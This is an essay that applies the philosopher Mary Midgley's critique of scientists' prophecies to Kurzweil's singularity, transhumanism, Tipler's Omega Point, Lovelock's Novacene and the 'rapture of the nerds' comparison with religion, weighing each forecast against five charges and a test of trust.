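# Mary Midgley's critique of scientific prophecy, applied to the singularity and superintelligence

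## What Midgley objected to in scientists' prophecies

Mary Midgley (1919–2018) was a British moral philosopher who taught at Newcastle and published her first book, *Beast and Man*, in her late fifties. She wrote about animals and human nature, and for more than thirty years she argued with eminent scientists who ended sober books on biology or physics by predicting that superhuman beings would succeed humanity. She thought these forecasts were religious prophecy presented as science.

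Three newer ideas are open to the same complaint. Williams, in *The Singularity Is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil's definition of the singularity as a future period when technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to exceed human biological limits, including ageing and death. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's future potential. Midgley built most of her case against older targets in the 1980s and early 1990s, so whether it fits these ideas needs checking point by point.

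### Myth, faith and religion

The central text is Midgley (1987), *Evolution as a Religion*, a paper in the journal *Zygon* that condenses the argument of her book of the same name. She begins by calling evolution the creation myth of the age. She uses "myth" to mean a story with great symbolic power "independent of its truth", not a false story. She accepted Darwin's theory and still thought it affected people as a myth.

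In *The Myths We Live By* (2003), Midgley describes myths as "imaginative patterns", networks of symbols that suggest particular ways of interpreting the world. They determine which facts people notice before anyone forms a literal description. One of her examples is the machine imagery of the seventeenth century. Because of it, people still tend to picture living things as clockwork that they could take apart and remake, and so they talk confidently of "genetic engineering". A critic who shows that the singularity is a myth in this sense has shown that it influences what people notice, but not whether it will happen.

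For Midgley, faith is mainly a sense of having a place within a larger ordered whole whose aims give point to one's own. Factual beliefs may follow, as Marxists acquire expectations about the future, but the attitude comes first. She refuses to define religion sharply. She argues that belief in God cannot be the dividing line, because Taoism and early Buddhism lack it, and neither can belief in an immortal soul, which early Judaism seems to have done without. Instead, she offers a loose set of elements, including priesthoods, prophecies, heresy-hunting and the confident promise of a future heaven. A system of thought is "serving as a religion" when it has enough of these elements and people live by it and try to convert others to it. Golf does not qualify, even for devoted players, because it has no supporting body of argument.

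Midgley thought reverence for the universe was a proper part of the scientific spirit, so she did not mean "religious" as an insult. She was not defending a creed of her own either. She was a chaplain's daughter, but she told the interviewer for Prospect's *Looking at the world as a whole* (2018) that she had tried prayer and "nothing came back".

### Omega Man

Her main example comes from a 1979 book on the chemical origins of life by the molecular biologist William Day. Midgley reports that Day deals soberly with proteins and theories of the primal soup, then turns to the future in his last chapter. He holds that evolution is essentially a development of intelligence. He therefore predicts that humanity will split into types with different mental faculties, and that a new species, "Omega man", will emerge from them with powers that people can picture only through their image of the supernatural.

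Day also argues that the next major step in evolution may come soon, because the intervals between such steps have steadily shrunk. On his shortened curve, Omega man could succeed humanity in fewer than 10,000 years. Natural selection cannot work that fast, so Day finds it unavoidable that "Man will make him."

Midgley takes this last step as a reference to genetic engineering, though Day's text also allows for "mechanical amplification". She notices that Day began with a forecast about evolution and, when evolution proved too slow, kept the conclusion and changed the mechanism. She infers that he kept it because he wanted it to be true, since people who have put their faith in continued ascent find it unbearable that the ascent might stop. Even if she is right about his motives, the forecast could still come true, so her critique has to rest on her objections to his reasoning.

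### Five charges

Midgley did not number these objections or keep them apart. Separated, they come to five, and each can hold or fail without the rest.

1. The forecaster borrows authority from a science that does not support the forecast.
2. The forecaster turns a past trend into a law of ascent.
3. The forecaster confuses prediction with ideal, so that the future is obligatory because it is inevitable and inevitable because it is good.
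4. The forecaster treats intelligence as one quantity and ranks it above other goods.
5. The forecaster encourages people to shelve present problems in the hope of rescue.

Day writes as though Omega man were a prediction of biology. Midgley replies, under charge 1, that this biology comes from Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher who popularised Lamarck's picture of an escalator rising from lifeless matter through plants and animals to humanity and on to higher things. Darwin distrusted that picture. In his theory of natural selection, species form something like a radiating bush or a seaweed, and change, stability and regression are all limited responses to particular environments. Borrowing from science in Day's way is a form of scientism, which means treating science as the only source of knowledge or claiming its authority for what it has not shown. Midgley later called scientism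 a "new sedative", and Shand, in his review *What is Philosophy For? by Mary Midgley* (2021), insists that she was in no way against science.

When Midgley complained about such passages to scientists, some of them told her that everyone knows not to take last chapters seriously, and that they were fluff for the general public. She thought this made matters worse, since the general public is the audience least able to defend itself. She recommended Plato's practice of putting the myth at the end, saying that it is a myth, and explaining how it bears on the serious argument. Charge 1 is therefore narrow, since an author can easily escape it by withdrawing the forecast's claim to scientific standing, without changing the forecast itself.

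Day could drop Darwin's name and argue only that big steps have come faster and faster, so another is nearly due. Darwin wrote that "no innate tendency to progressive development exists", and he saw no reason to expect any observed change to continue indefinitely, or to single out growing intelligence as the core of the process. This objection is charge 2, and it works well against a guarantee but less well against a trend for which someone can supply a cause, as Kurzweil tries to do for technology with his "law of accelerating returns". Midgley says little about the shrinking intervals themselves, beyond calling the argument "amazingly thin".

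Charge 3 rests on a distinction Midgley draws at the end of the paper between predictions, which are supported by factual evidence, and ideals, which are supported by considerations of value. A prophet may offer both, as long as neither replaces the other. Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, expected "major efforts to improve the nature of man himself" within ten thousand years, so long as war, pollution or "rabid anti-science fanatics" did not get in the way. Midgley paraphrases the mood of such appeals as a belief that intelligence ought to go further, will go further and must go further, and yet that this time its fate is in our hands. But if the advance is coming regardless, nobody needs to be recruited to bring it about. She finds the same muddle in Marxist writings and in Matthew's gospel, where people act so that a prophecy may come true. The sociobiologist Edward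 O. Wilson looked forward to a "genetically accurate and hence completely fair code of ethics", and his "hence" confuses the two kinds of support by treating factual accuracy as proof of fairness.

Charge 4 combines a claim about measurement with one about value. The biologist Joshua Lederberg said that the main obstacle to making supermen was ignorance of their biochemistry. Midgley answered that nobody had said what the superman was meant to be. She asked whether he would be a super-Einstein, a super-Buddha, a super-Napoleon or some compromise by committee, and where superwomen came in. The usual reply is that the project needs only more intelligence, as measured by tests. She thought this quantity was a convenience of the social sciences, no more likely to come in a neat genetic package than speed in racehorses. Intelligence in the ordinary sense includes imagination, good sense and decent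 aims. Cleverness without these is a power like any other, and an added danger in bad hands. She also thought it incoherent for the lesser to design the greater. Her point about value applies equally to a successor made of silicon, although her point about genes does not.

Theodosius Dobzhansky, a geneticist Midgley respected, held a gentler version of the Omega faith, but he worried about what the ranking meant for everyone else. If a few geniuses make the intellectual advances, he asked, what are the multitudes for? He decided that they had not lived in vain, provided that they too tried to climb. Midgley asked in what spirit anyone could write that as the epitaph of nearly the whole human race. She found no such worry in Day and Crick, who she thought were designing a being in their own improved image.

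Midgley treats charge 5 briefly. She argues that famine, the arms race and the erosion of the biosphere are too urgent for a breeding programme to solve, because people "are not fruit flies" and take twenty years to grow up. She also thinks that long-term aims should have value in themselves, as peace does, and that people can start practising them today. She sees a blueprint for superior beings as a mere expedient, likely to consume resources and "perhaps" to make people postpone their problems until the superpeople arrive. She is right to say "perhaps", since she names no problem that anyone had actually postponed because of Omega man. Her objection that breeding is too slow also depends on the length of human generations.

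### The railway backers

Defenders of these genetic engineering and artificial intelligence projects usually told doubters that they lacked faith in science. People had once doubted that a train could exceed twenty miles an hour, the defenders said, and George and Robert Stephenson had proved them wrong. Midgley took the comparison seriously and used it against the defenders.

Midgley says that all bold work needs faith, and that the Stephensons and their backers needed it too. But the Stephensons were experienced engineers who tested their work at every step. Their faith was limited, and they could to some extent give reasons for it. Their backers could see what they were doing, and relied partly on those reasons and partly on a direct impression of the engineers' characters and attitude to their work. Blind faith requires the same confidence without such grounds. It can occur in science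 as well as in other fields, since there is as much bad science as bad history or bad law.

This is her test for when a forecast deserves trust. Applying it means asking whether the forecasters have built and tested the earlier stages, whether outsiders can inspect the results, and whether the claim stays close to what they have shown. Day fails the test because he has neither an early model of Omega man nor a description of what he proposes to make. A forecast can fail and still come true, since the test only concerns trust. The verdict can also change over time, because a wild guess in one decade may be backed by working machinery in the next. The impression a promoter makes in person is the weakest of the grounds she allows, and many investors have lost money by relying on it.

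### From biologists to physicists

Midgley returned to the subject in her 1990 Gifford Lectures at Edinburgh, which she published as *Science As Salvation* (1992). She opens the book by conceding that the idea of reaching salvation through science is "by no means nonsense", only badly confused. Most of her targets are now physicists, and the prophecies cover the universe rather than just the species.

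J. D. Bernal, a physicist and Marxist, links the two sets of targets. In a 1929 utopia, he supposed that life after the revolution might become dull, and that an "aristocracy of scientific intelligence" would then start new ventures, gradually become the government, and eventually "emerge as a new species and leave humanity behind". In her Zygon paper, Midgley uses this to explain why Day expected, without giving a good reason, that the new type of human would be reproductively isolated. She suggests the idea seemed natural because people had already imagined scientists as a separate caste. *Science as Salvation* takes up Bernal's cosmic plans. *Pork Pie in the Sky*, an editorial about the book in the journal *Philosophy*, reprints a passage she quotes, in which humanity colonises most of the universe and converts the stars into "efficient heat-engines". Bernal moves from forecast to command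 within a sentence, an example of charge 3, when he writes that the stars "cannot be allowed to continue in their own way".

Freeman Dyson, a physicist who acknowledged Bernal's influence, proposed adapting human beings to live outdoors on Mars. Midgley replies that the burden of proof is on him. A pig's skeleton rules out flight, so a biologist who wants funds for winged pigs must first explain how to get round the skeleton. Dyson owes the same sort of explanation, and he would need at least as much to pass the railway test.

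A second proposal of Dyson's went much further. In *The Idea of Salvation Through Science*, an article from the same year as the book, Midgley describes his scheme for escaping the second law of thermodynamics, under which usable energy runs down until life becomes impossible. Our descendants would become computer programs running on something like cosmic dust, and would save energy by living very slowly and hibernating. Midgley playfully pictures them waking now and then to talk quietly about mathematics. Still, Dyson is the hardest of her targets to criticise. He published the scheme in a physics journal, where specialists could check it, and a question about what physical law permits does not depend on the escalator. Charges 1 and 2 therefore have much less force against him. Her stronger point is that the wish for such an existence comes from the premise that life now has no meaning unless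 the species lasts for ever.

The charges apply again to John Barrow and Frank Tipler's book on the anthropic principle, the family of arguments that links features of the universe to the existence of observers. The book describes an "Omega Point", when life will have gained control of all matter and forces in every logically possible universe and stored an infinite amount of information. A footnote adds that a theologian might call such life omnipotent, omnipresent and omniscient. Midgley asks why storing information should be the goal of anything, since storage is for use, as Aristotle pointed out. This is charge 4 with information in place of intelligence, because one measurable quantity has become the purpose of the cosmos without any argument that it should be.

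She ends the article by naming two "groundless superstitions" that pass for science. One is belief in predestined progress, which charge 2 already covers. The other is the conviction that people are really the same as computer programs, which falls outside the five charges because it concerns what a mind is. She gives little argument in the article for calling this conviction groundless.

### The singularity by name

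Midgley's last book, *What Is Philosophy For?*, appeared in September 2018, a few weeks before she died. Its table of contents, as listed on the Karnac Books website, shows how much space she gave to machines. Part III is titled "Mindlessness and Machine Worship". Part IV, "Singularities and the Cosmos", begins with the chapters "What Kind of Singularity?" and "Can Intelligence be Measured?"

In a Goodreads review of *What Is Philosophy for?*, Humphrey J. (2020) says that Midgley regards the singularity as a manic and less soulful caricature of Christian eschatology (the doctrine of the last things), and that she relies on quotations from Noam Chomsky to dismiss it. This is thin evidence, because none of the sentences that Goodreads reviewers quote from the book mentions the singularity. "Caricature" is the reviewer's word and may not be Midgley's.

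The quotations do bear on measurement. On page 156 Midgley describes reasoning as "a vast range of activities", including pondering, brooding, comparing, doubting and proposing. If she is right, a single scale of intelligence must leave out most of reasoning, and charge 4 no longer depends on anything about genes. Another reader, Kevin Crowe (2024), reports a bolder claim, that intelligence requires a degree of consciousness, which humans share with other animals and which circuits cannot have. The five charges criticize a forecaster's reasons, whereas a proof that machines cannot be intelligent would refute the forecast however good those reasons were. Such a proof would need a theory of consciousness, and the reviewers do not describe one.

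Crowe adds that she criticised people who fear machine intelligence as well as those who welcome it. A third reader, Todd (2021), gives her reason, which is that stories of computers taking control are fine as science fiction, but people who believe them stop thinking critically about nearer problems, such as the loss of jobs to automation. This is charge 5 applied to fear instead of hope. A reader of the Portuguese edition quotes her alternative view that human choices will determine what happens to us, and that even the most admirable machines cannot choose better than the people who are supposed to be programming them. She concludes that we would do better to rely on our own minds than to wait for matter to do the job.

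## Does the charge fit Kurzweil and transhumanism?

Ray Kurzweil was an inventor for decades before he became known for forecasts. According to The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, a review of his 2024 book, his early work led to the flatbed scanner, the first reading machine for the blind and a synthesizer that Stevie Wonder had challenged him to build. That record of working machines counts somewhat in his favor on Midgley's railway test. Kurzweil also offers measurements, and dates near enough for readers to check. This makes him harder to criticize than Day, who offered neither for Omega man.

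### What Kurzweil predicts

The argument starts from what Kurzweil calls the law of accelerating returns in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) restates the law as the claim that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. Kurzweil's example in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004) was that engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, whereas they now use computers that work out many of the details of their successors.

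Kurzweil thinks most forecasters go wrong by assuming that the current rate of change will stay constant. In his parable, lily pads that double every few days cover less than 1 percent of a lake, so the owner goes on holiday. After seven more doublings, they cover the whole lake and have killed the fish.

Kurzweil places this law within a history of the universe that has six epochs. The first four are physics and chemistry, biology, brains, and technology. In the fifth, technology merges with human intelligence, and in the sixth "The Universe Wakes Up" as intelligence spreads through it. He expects machines to match human abilities by 2029 and the singularity to arrive around 2045. By then, he says, people will have extended their brains with "virtual neurons in the cloud", machines too small to see will be repairing their bodies from inside, and they will be able to live as long as they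 want.

### Kurzweil's curves and Day's

If each of Day's shrinking intervals is half the one before, all the evolutionary steps, however many, fit into twice the length of the first interval, and the curve goes to infinity at a definite date. Kurzweil's growth instead doubles at fixed intervals, so it always stays finite, and he says that he uses "singularity" as a metaphor. Midgley wanted authors to label their myths as myths, as Plato did, and Kurzweil does so for this word.

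He also writes of a "knee of the curve", where growth turns explosive, but an exponential curve has no such point. On ordinary axes it seems to bend, but the bend moves when the scale changes, and on the logarithmic axes of Kurzweil's 2024 graph the trend is roughly a straight line. So he cannot get 2045 from the curve alone. He also needs a threshold, and the one Williams quotes is that the machine intelligence created in that year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. A threshold of a thousand times would have given an earlier year.

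The measurements are still far better than anything Day had. Kurzweil reports that, after adjusting for inflation, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when he wrote the 2024 book as in 2005. That is between thirteen and fourteen doublings, or about one every sixteen months. His graph runs from 1939 to 2023, and he says rougher figures extend the trend back to the 1880s.

A second curve in the 2005 chapter looks much more like Day's. Kurzweil says that the rate of "paradigm shift", or change in fundamental technical approach, doubles every decade. A century's worth of progress at today's rate should therefore take only 25 years. The sum works if the first decade runs at double speed and yields 20 years of progress, the second runs at four times the speed and yields 40, and the next five years run at eight times the speed and yield the last 40. Over ten decades, the same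 sum gives the twenty-first century about 20,000 years of progress. But nobody can say what a year of progress is, so nobody can check whether the world had twenty years' worth of it between 2000 and 2014, as he predicted. What counts as a paradigm shift also depends on who draws up the list, as it does with Day's major steps.

### The five charges

To some extent, Kurzweil borrows authority from a science that does not support him. He describes exponential growth as "a feature of any evolutionary process", including technology, but Darwin's theory does not imply this. Computing prices have still fallen as he says, regardless of his claims about biology, and without those prices the six epochs would give no dates. Charge 1 therefore applies to the epochs but hardly affects his forecast about computers.

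The arguments for and against charge 2, that Kurzweil turns a trend into a law, are more evenly balanced. He identifies a cause for the trend, since better computers help engineers design better computers. He answers the worry about physical limits by arguing that the trend is older than the transistor and will outlast it. Morgan (2025), in *The Singularity Is a Mirror*, an otherwise hostile review, cites MIT professor Charles Leiserson's view that Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, lost its predictive power around 2016. Kurzweil's price series kept climbing after that. The trend's history makes his prediction reasonable, but "law" is too strong a word for it, because nothing guarantees a successor each time an old technology runs out.

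Kurzweil is most open to charge 3, the confusion of prediction with ideal. The 2005 chapter describes the coming epoch as "neither utopian nor dystopian". But in another passage of the book, which Dorobantu (2021) quotes at length in *Why the Future Might Actually Need Us*, Kurzweil says that intelligence turns the "dumb" matter of the universe into "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence", and calls this "the ultimate destiny of the Singularity and of the universe". The word "destiny" makes the outcome sound certain and fitting. Kurzweil has no evidence that the universe has a purpose, though he does have evidence that bears on whether machines will become capable.

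Charge 4 concerns treating intelligence as a single quantity, and Kurzweil provides many examples. He writes in 2005 that by the end of the century the machine part of people's minds will outdo the unaided brain by a factor of "trillions of trillions". For 2045, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him promising a billionfold increase, while the 2024 book has people gaining millions of times their natural computing power. These figures could differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and it is hard to see how anyone could tell which is right, because only the computations can be counted. He also expects machines to acquire "emotional and moral intelligence", but he doesn't explain why good sense or decent aims should grow with the number of calculations per second.

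Morgan objects to the same point on different grounds. He accepts that computers keep improving but says they will never merge with minds, because soul and mind are immaterial. Midgley's objection is easier to defend because it doesn't assume an immaterial soul. She only has to point out that having plenty of one useful thing doesn't mean having plenty of everything worth having.

The remaining charge, charge 5, is that the prophecy encourages people to shelve present problems. In 2005 Kurzweil dismissed the worry that longer lives would exhaust the planet's resources, because it "ignores comparably radical wealth creation from nanotechnology and strong AI". In his 2024 book, quoted in The New Republic, he predicts that fighting over many kinds of goods will come to seem as silly as fighting over a PDF. Sarosiek (2025) makes a complaint similar to Midgley's in *Ray Kurzweil’s manifesto of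 technological utopia*, that Kurzweil neglects the ethical and social dilemmas such changes would bring. Midgley's point that breeding is too slow no longer applies, and cheap solar power and new drugs would plainly help with present ills. But a nearer date also makes waiting more tempting, because someone might put off a decision about the climate for a machine due in twenty years, though nobody would for a being due in 10,000.

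### The forecasting record

Dated predictions can fail, and several of Kurzweil's have. He wrote that by 2009 computers would "disappear" and that glasses and contact lenses would write images directly onto the retina. At a conference in 2003, the biologist James Watson guessed that within fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil replied that such drugs were five to ten years away. None arrived in that time, and the weight-loss drugs that later succeeded work largely by reducing appetite. In 2010 Kurzweil scored his own accuracy at 86 percent, though *Machines of Loving Grace* notes that some independent estimates are much lower.

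Kurzweil's predictions have been most accurate on computing and AI. In 1990 he expected a computer to beat the best human chess players before the end of the decade, and Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 1999 he predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, which requires it to pass for human in conversation. Many people thought this preposterous. By 2024, he says, an AI had to appear less capable than it was to seem human.

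Recent forecasting results suggest that Kurzweil's sceptics made the common error of underestimating AI progress. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a range of forecasts, including his own, against eighteen months of progress.

| What they forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
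| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open mathematics problem of Millennium Prize rank | Median AI researcher, December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

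The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress most. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had given the mathematics result a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027. He blames part of his error on failing to see that, on a logarithmic curve, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as big as one from 10 to 20. Kurzweil makes nearly the same complaint about straight-line thinking.

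At least one group of forecasters did well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40 percent on FrontierMath for 2025, and the actual result was 40.7 percent. Todd also wasn't scoring Kurzweil's predictions, and eighteen months is a short time over which to test a theory about centuries. Todd's results still make it much harder to dismiss the 2029 date as a fantasy.

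The test scores don't give comparable support to the rest of the prophecy. Even economic effects have been slow to follow them. Todd, like most forecasters, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. Claims about life extension need evidence from trials in living bodies, which take years however fast the computers run. Midgley's railway test requires a working earlier model, and nobody has yet shown one that stops people ageing.

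No benchmark tests whether a person would survive uploading, the transfer of their mind into a computer. Kurzweil defines himself as "a pattern that persists in time", and compares a mind to a picture file that looks the same on a floppy disk or a memory stick. The owner of a picture doesn't care which copy survives, but a dying person might care very much whether the thing that wakes up in the machine is them or merely resembles them. As for the sixth epoch, even a perfect score on every possible test would not show that the universe has a purpose, or that turning stars into computing material would be good.

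### Transhumanism as choice and as destiny

Many transhumanists need no cosmic story. They propose that people who want longer lives or better memories should be free to have them if the technology works. Kurzweil sometimes writes this way too. "Our mortality will be in our own hands," he says, and he adds that living as long as we want is "a subtly different statement from saying we will live forever". He argues that death takes away the things that give life meaning, such as love, humour and creative work. Here he supports an ideal by appealing to values, as Midgley thought people should, so Charge 3 mostly doesn't apply. She would still ask that the scheme "compete on its own merits with other proposed human schemes", and cheap malaria treatment might have a stronger claim.

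The choice and destiny versions of transhumanism differ in how they treat people who refuse enhancement. If transhumanism is a choice, their refusal doesn't make anything the transhumanist said false. The destiny version leaves little room for them. Kurzweil writes that after the singularity there will be "no distinction" between human and machine, and he mentions "unenhanced biological humanity" only as the group to whom the change will look like a rupture in history. He cannot promise everyone a free choice and also know how everyone will choose. The New Republic reports him asking why anyone would ever choose to die, which suggests he thinks the answer is obvious. It probably is for most healthy people on most days, but that is a prediction about preferences and gives nobody a duty to merge with machines.

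### Was Midgley unfair to Tipler?

Kurzweil's sixth epoch belongs to the same genre as Frank Tipler's Omega Point, and the astronomer Milan Ćirković has complained about how philosophers treat that genre. *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, which he wrote in 2002, lists some two hundred works on the far future of stars, galaxies and the universe. His entry for Midgley's *Science as Salvation* describes its critique of Tipler's theory as "over-skeptical and often-rhetorical". He criticizes the philosopher Graham Oppy more sharply, for unfairly judging the whole field by Tipler's work.

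"Often-rhetorical" is fair, as her winged pigs show. "Over-skeptical" is harder to defend, because Ćirković himself finds Tipler's quasi-religious terms "mostly just funny or absurd". The yardstick complaint would not fit her well either, since her book also takes on Bernal and Dyson. But she missed that physicists test one another's ideas about these subjects, as his list makes plain. Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman argued in 2000, against Dyson, that life cannot be eternal, and others then tried to rescue some of his optimism. Tipler's Omega Point model requires a universe that eventually collapses. Observations since 1998 have made that very unlikely, which damaged the model more than any remark about its religious tone.

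Ćirković concedes that forecasts about life and intelligence have a different basis from forecasts about stars, because nobody has a deep predictive theory of life or intelligence. Kurzweil's forecast of a last epoch depends on such a theory.

### Lovelock's Novacene

James Lovelock is an awkward case for Midgley's admirers. She championed in print his Gaia hypothesis, that the Earth regulates itself like a giant organism. But in *Novacene* (2019), published the year after her death, he gave humanity the role of producing its own successors.

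Dorobantu calls Lovelock's view the "midwife" proposal and discusses it alongside Kurzweil's. Lovelock supposes that the cosmos is fundamentally made of information and has consistently favoured intelligence. In his account, photosynthesis let Gaia capture sunlight, and steam engines let it turn stored sunlight into work. He expects machines that redesign themselves, which he calls cyborgs, to turn sunlight into information and to think roughly 10,000 times faster than people. Kurzweil expects humans to merge with the machines, but Lovelock expects humans to fall behind and enjoy a "peaceful retirement". He thinks the machines will keep humans on because living things help to cool the planet. "We have played our part", he writes, and we should rejoice as understanding spreads out from the Earth.

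Dorobantu asks why a superintelligence would worry about an overheating Sun that won't be a problem for a few hundred million years. He adds that the superintelligence might keep every living thing except humans, who have done more than any other species to upset the planet's temperature.

Most of the charges apply to Lovelock. He presents a cosmic preference for intelligence as a finding about nature (charge 1), infers a guaranteed next stage from the previous ones (charge 2), and asks people to be glad of their replacement because it is coming (charge 3). None of this follows from the Gaia hypothesis, so Midgley could have kept the hypothesis while rejecting the prophecy. Gaia is a claim about how living things affect temperature and air, and researchers can investigate it by measuring both.

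Midgley would have found it harder to separate Gaia from the Novacene on grounds of tone. The philosopher Anthony O'Hear observes that her holistic view of nature "itself has religious overtones", and her account of faith as belonging to a larger whole fits both ideas equally well. To accept Gaia and reject the Novacene, she would have needed to show that the cosmos has no preference for intelligence, or at least that Lovelock had given no good reason to think it does.

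## The "rapture of the nerds" and later comparisons with religion

Some evangelical Christians expect a day, which they call the Rapture, when the faithful will rise to meet Christ in the air. "The rapture of the nerds" is a joke about people who expect roughly the same thing from computers. The five-word joke is far better known than Midgley's comparison of scientists' forecasts with religion, for which she first needed a long argument about what religion is.

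### Where the phrase comes from

People usually credit the phrase "rapture of the nerds" to the Scottish science fiction writer Ken MacLeod and his 1998 novel *The Cassini Division*. MacLeod's wording was "the Rapture for nerds", as quoted in Shalizi's review of the novel, *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*. The character Ellen Ngwethu says it to mock the Outwarders, who have become posthuman.

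MacLeod's 1998 novel contains the earliest printed use of the phrase that can be found, but he may not have invented it. In *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (2012), an online discussion in which Jon Lebkowsky, Ted Newcomb and others questioned the two novelists, Stross wrote that "Ken says he acquired" the phrase elsewhere. Stross couldn't remember where, but said he would ask again.

The comparison with religion is older than MacLeod's novel. In December 1996, two years before the novel was published, a contributor to a mailing list wrote, "There is no heaven, there will be no Singularity", and called for hard work instead. Eliezer Yudkowsky (1996), who later became known for warning that AI could kill everyone, replied under the heading "Singularity-worship" that nobody should accuse him of "lying idle", since he had published a practical guide to enhancing intelligence. The exchange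 contains both charge 5 and an answer to it. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who popularised the word "singularity", had already raised the comparison in his afterword to a 1986 novel. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes the afterword, in which he called it "an ironic accident of the calendar" that religious excitement about the year 2000 should coincide with "objective evidence" of a coming singularity.

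Believers made the joke too. The technology business magazine Red Herring (1999) reported that the Extropians, an early transhumanist group, jokingly called the changes they expected by the 2030s "the technorapture". By 2008 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum was using "the rapture of the geeks", in *Waiting for the Rapture*. Doctorow and Stross called their 2012 novel *The Rapture of the Nerds*, and Stross said that uploading to "AI heaven" would be "kind of cool". MacLeod's fiction was less friendly to transhumanists, and Hanson (2000), in *MacLeod's Cassini Division*, told fellow transhumanists that "people like us are clearly the bad guys". But the posthumans in MacLeod's story really exist, so even there the joke doesn't imply that nothing will happen.

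### How far the parallel goes

The parallel usually has four parts: a date in the near future, a chosen few, new bodies and the end of death.

The most striking part of the comparison is the dates. In an essay on the website of the Oxford Martin School, Meghan O'Gieblyn recalls carrying a book by Kurzweil everywhere. She had grown up in a sect whose pastors "were always throwing out new dates for the Rapture", and she finds it strange that she wasn't more sceptical. Singularity forecasters have missed dates as well. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1962 that a machine able to design a better machine would probably arrive by 1978. In 2009 Kurzweil said that by 2024 technology could return him to a biological age of forty. But Kurzweil also made forecasts about chess and computing prices that people could check one by one as they came due, while nobody can check a date taken from scripture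 until the day comes. Vinge's 1993 prediction that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years wasn't far out, at least in mathematics.

The idea of a "chosen few" fits the singularity badly, because nobody has to believe in it to benefit from it. In 2024 Kurzweil told a conference audience that he imagined they would all be alive in five years, and that this could be enough for them to reach five hundred. He also hopes to recreate his father, who died in 1970, from fifty boxes of papers, DNA from the grave and other people's memories. Who benefits would depend on money and health instead. Kurzweil and the physician Terry Grossman have published a programme of diet, supplements and blood tests for people who want to live until the technology arrives.

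The hope for new bodies is a closer match, though Christians might not recognise it. Robert Geraci, the scholar of religion who has done most to set out the resemblance, explains in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that ancient Jewish and Christian writers expected the saved to receive glorified, angelic bodies. Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec expect minds to move into robots and eventually to do without physical bodies. Paul promised a better body, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil treat the body mainly as a hindrance to the mind. Their view is closer to that of the Gnostics, who thought of people as souls condemned to live in a dark material world.

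As for death, Kurzweil concedes that software faces "formidable obstacles to its enduring very long at all". Unlike life in heaven, life as software would depend on someone keeping the servers running.

The largest difference is that the singularity includes no judgment. In the Book of Revelation and similar texts, God defeats the evil powers that make good people suffer. In Moravec's and Kurzweil's accounts, the enemies are slow learning, forgetfulness and mortality. A persecuted believer could hope for justice from an apocalypse, but Kurzweil's forecast includes none.

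### Inheritance

Critics have used the comparison with religion in at least three ways. Some make a historical argument that ideas about AI inherit religious forms. Some use the comparison to debunk those ideas, and others use it to argue that the ideas serve the interests of the rich and powerful.

Geraci, who calls his subject "Apocalyptic AI", makes the comparison with religion a historical one, arguing that beliefs about uploading and transcendent machines result from pervasive Jewish and Christian apocalyptic beliefs. In *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, Geraci and Robinson (2019) summarize the pattern as a split between mind and body, a feeling of alienation, a glorious new world of computation, and human beings who enter it by leaving their mortal bodies. Geraci thinks the forecasts deserve study "whether or not they are plausible", because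 they affect funding and public debate, and he doesn't conclude that they are false.

Geraci has good evidence that the ideas spread, though their popularity doesn't show where they came from. Congress invited Kurzweil to speak on a nanotechnology bill, and a 2007 congressional report discussed the singularity. More than 1,200 people applied for the first 40 graduate places at Kurzweil's Singularity University. In Geraci's survey of robotics enthusiasts, 30 percent had read at least one of the books he discusses.

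Geraci's comparison with Japan bears more directly on origins. In Shinto, sacred power can reside in manufactured objects as well as natural ones, and in the early days of industrial robotics Shinto priests often performed rites when factories installed robots. In 1928 some Japanese people prayed to a golden automaton that Makoto Nishimura had built for the celebrations of Emperor Hirohito's accession. If religion shapes what people expect of robots, people in countries with different religions should tell different stories about them, as they do in Japan and the United States. But two countries are a small sample, and they differ in much besides religion. A simpler explanation for the wish to upload minds is that people everywhere have wanted to escape death, and some now see computers as a way to do it. Geraci admits that nobody could have predicted this wish from a study of ancient Christianity.

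Geraci and Robinson also published a criticism by Syed Mustafa Ali, who argued that Geraci's own work misses the history and politics of race and colonialism. Another contributor to their symposium, the anthropologist Beth Singler, traced both hopeful and fearful visions of AI to anxiety. She had observed a transhumanist conference, where speakers wanted to abolish suffering, and LessWrong, an online forum where some members dreaded a future superintelligence. Researchers can use such fieldwork to explain why a forecast grips people, but not to judge whether it is right, and Singler didn't try to.

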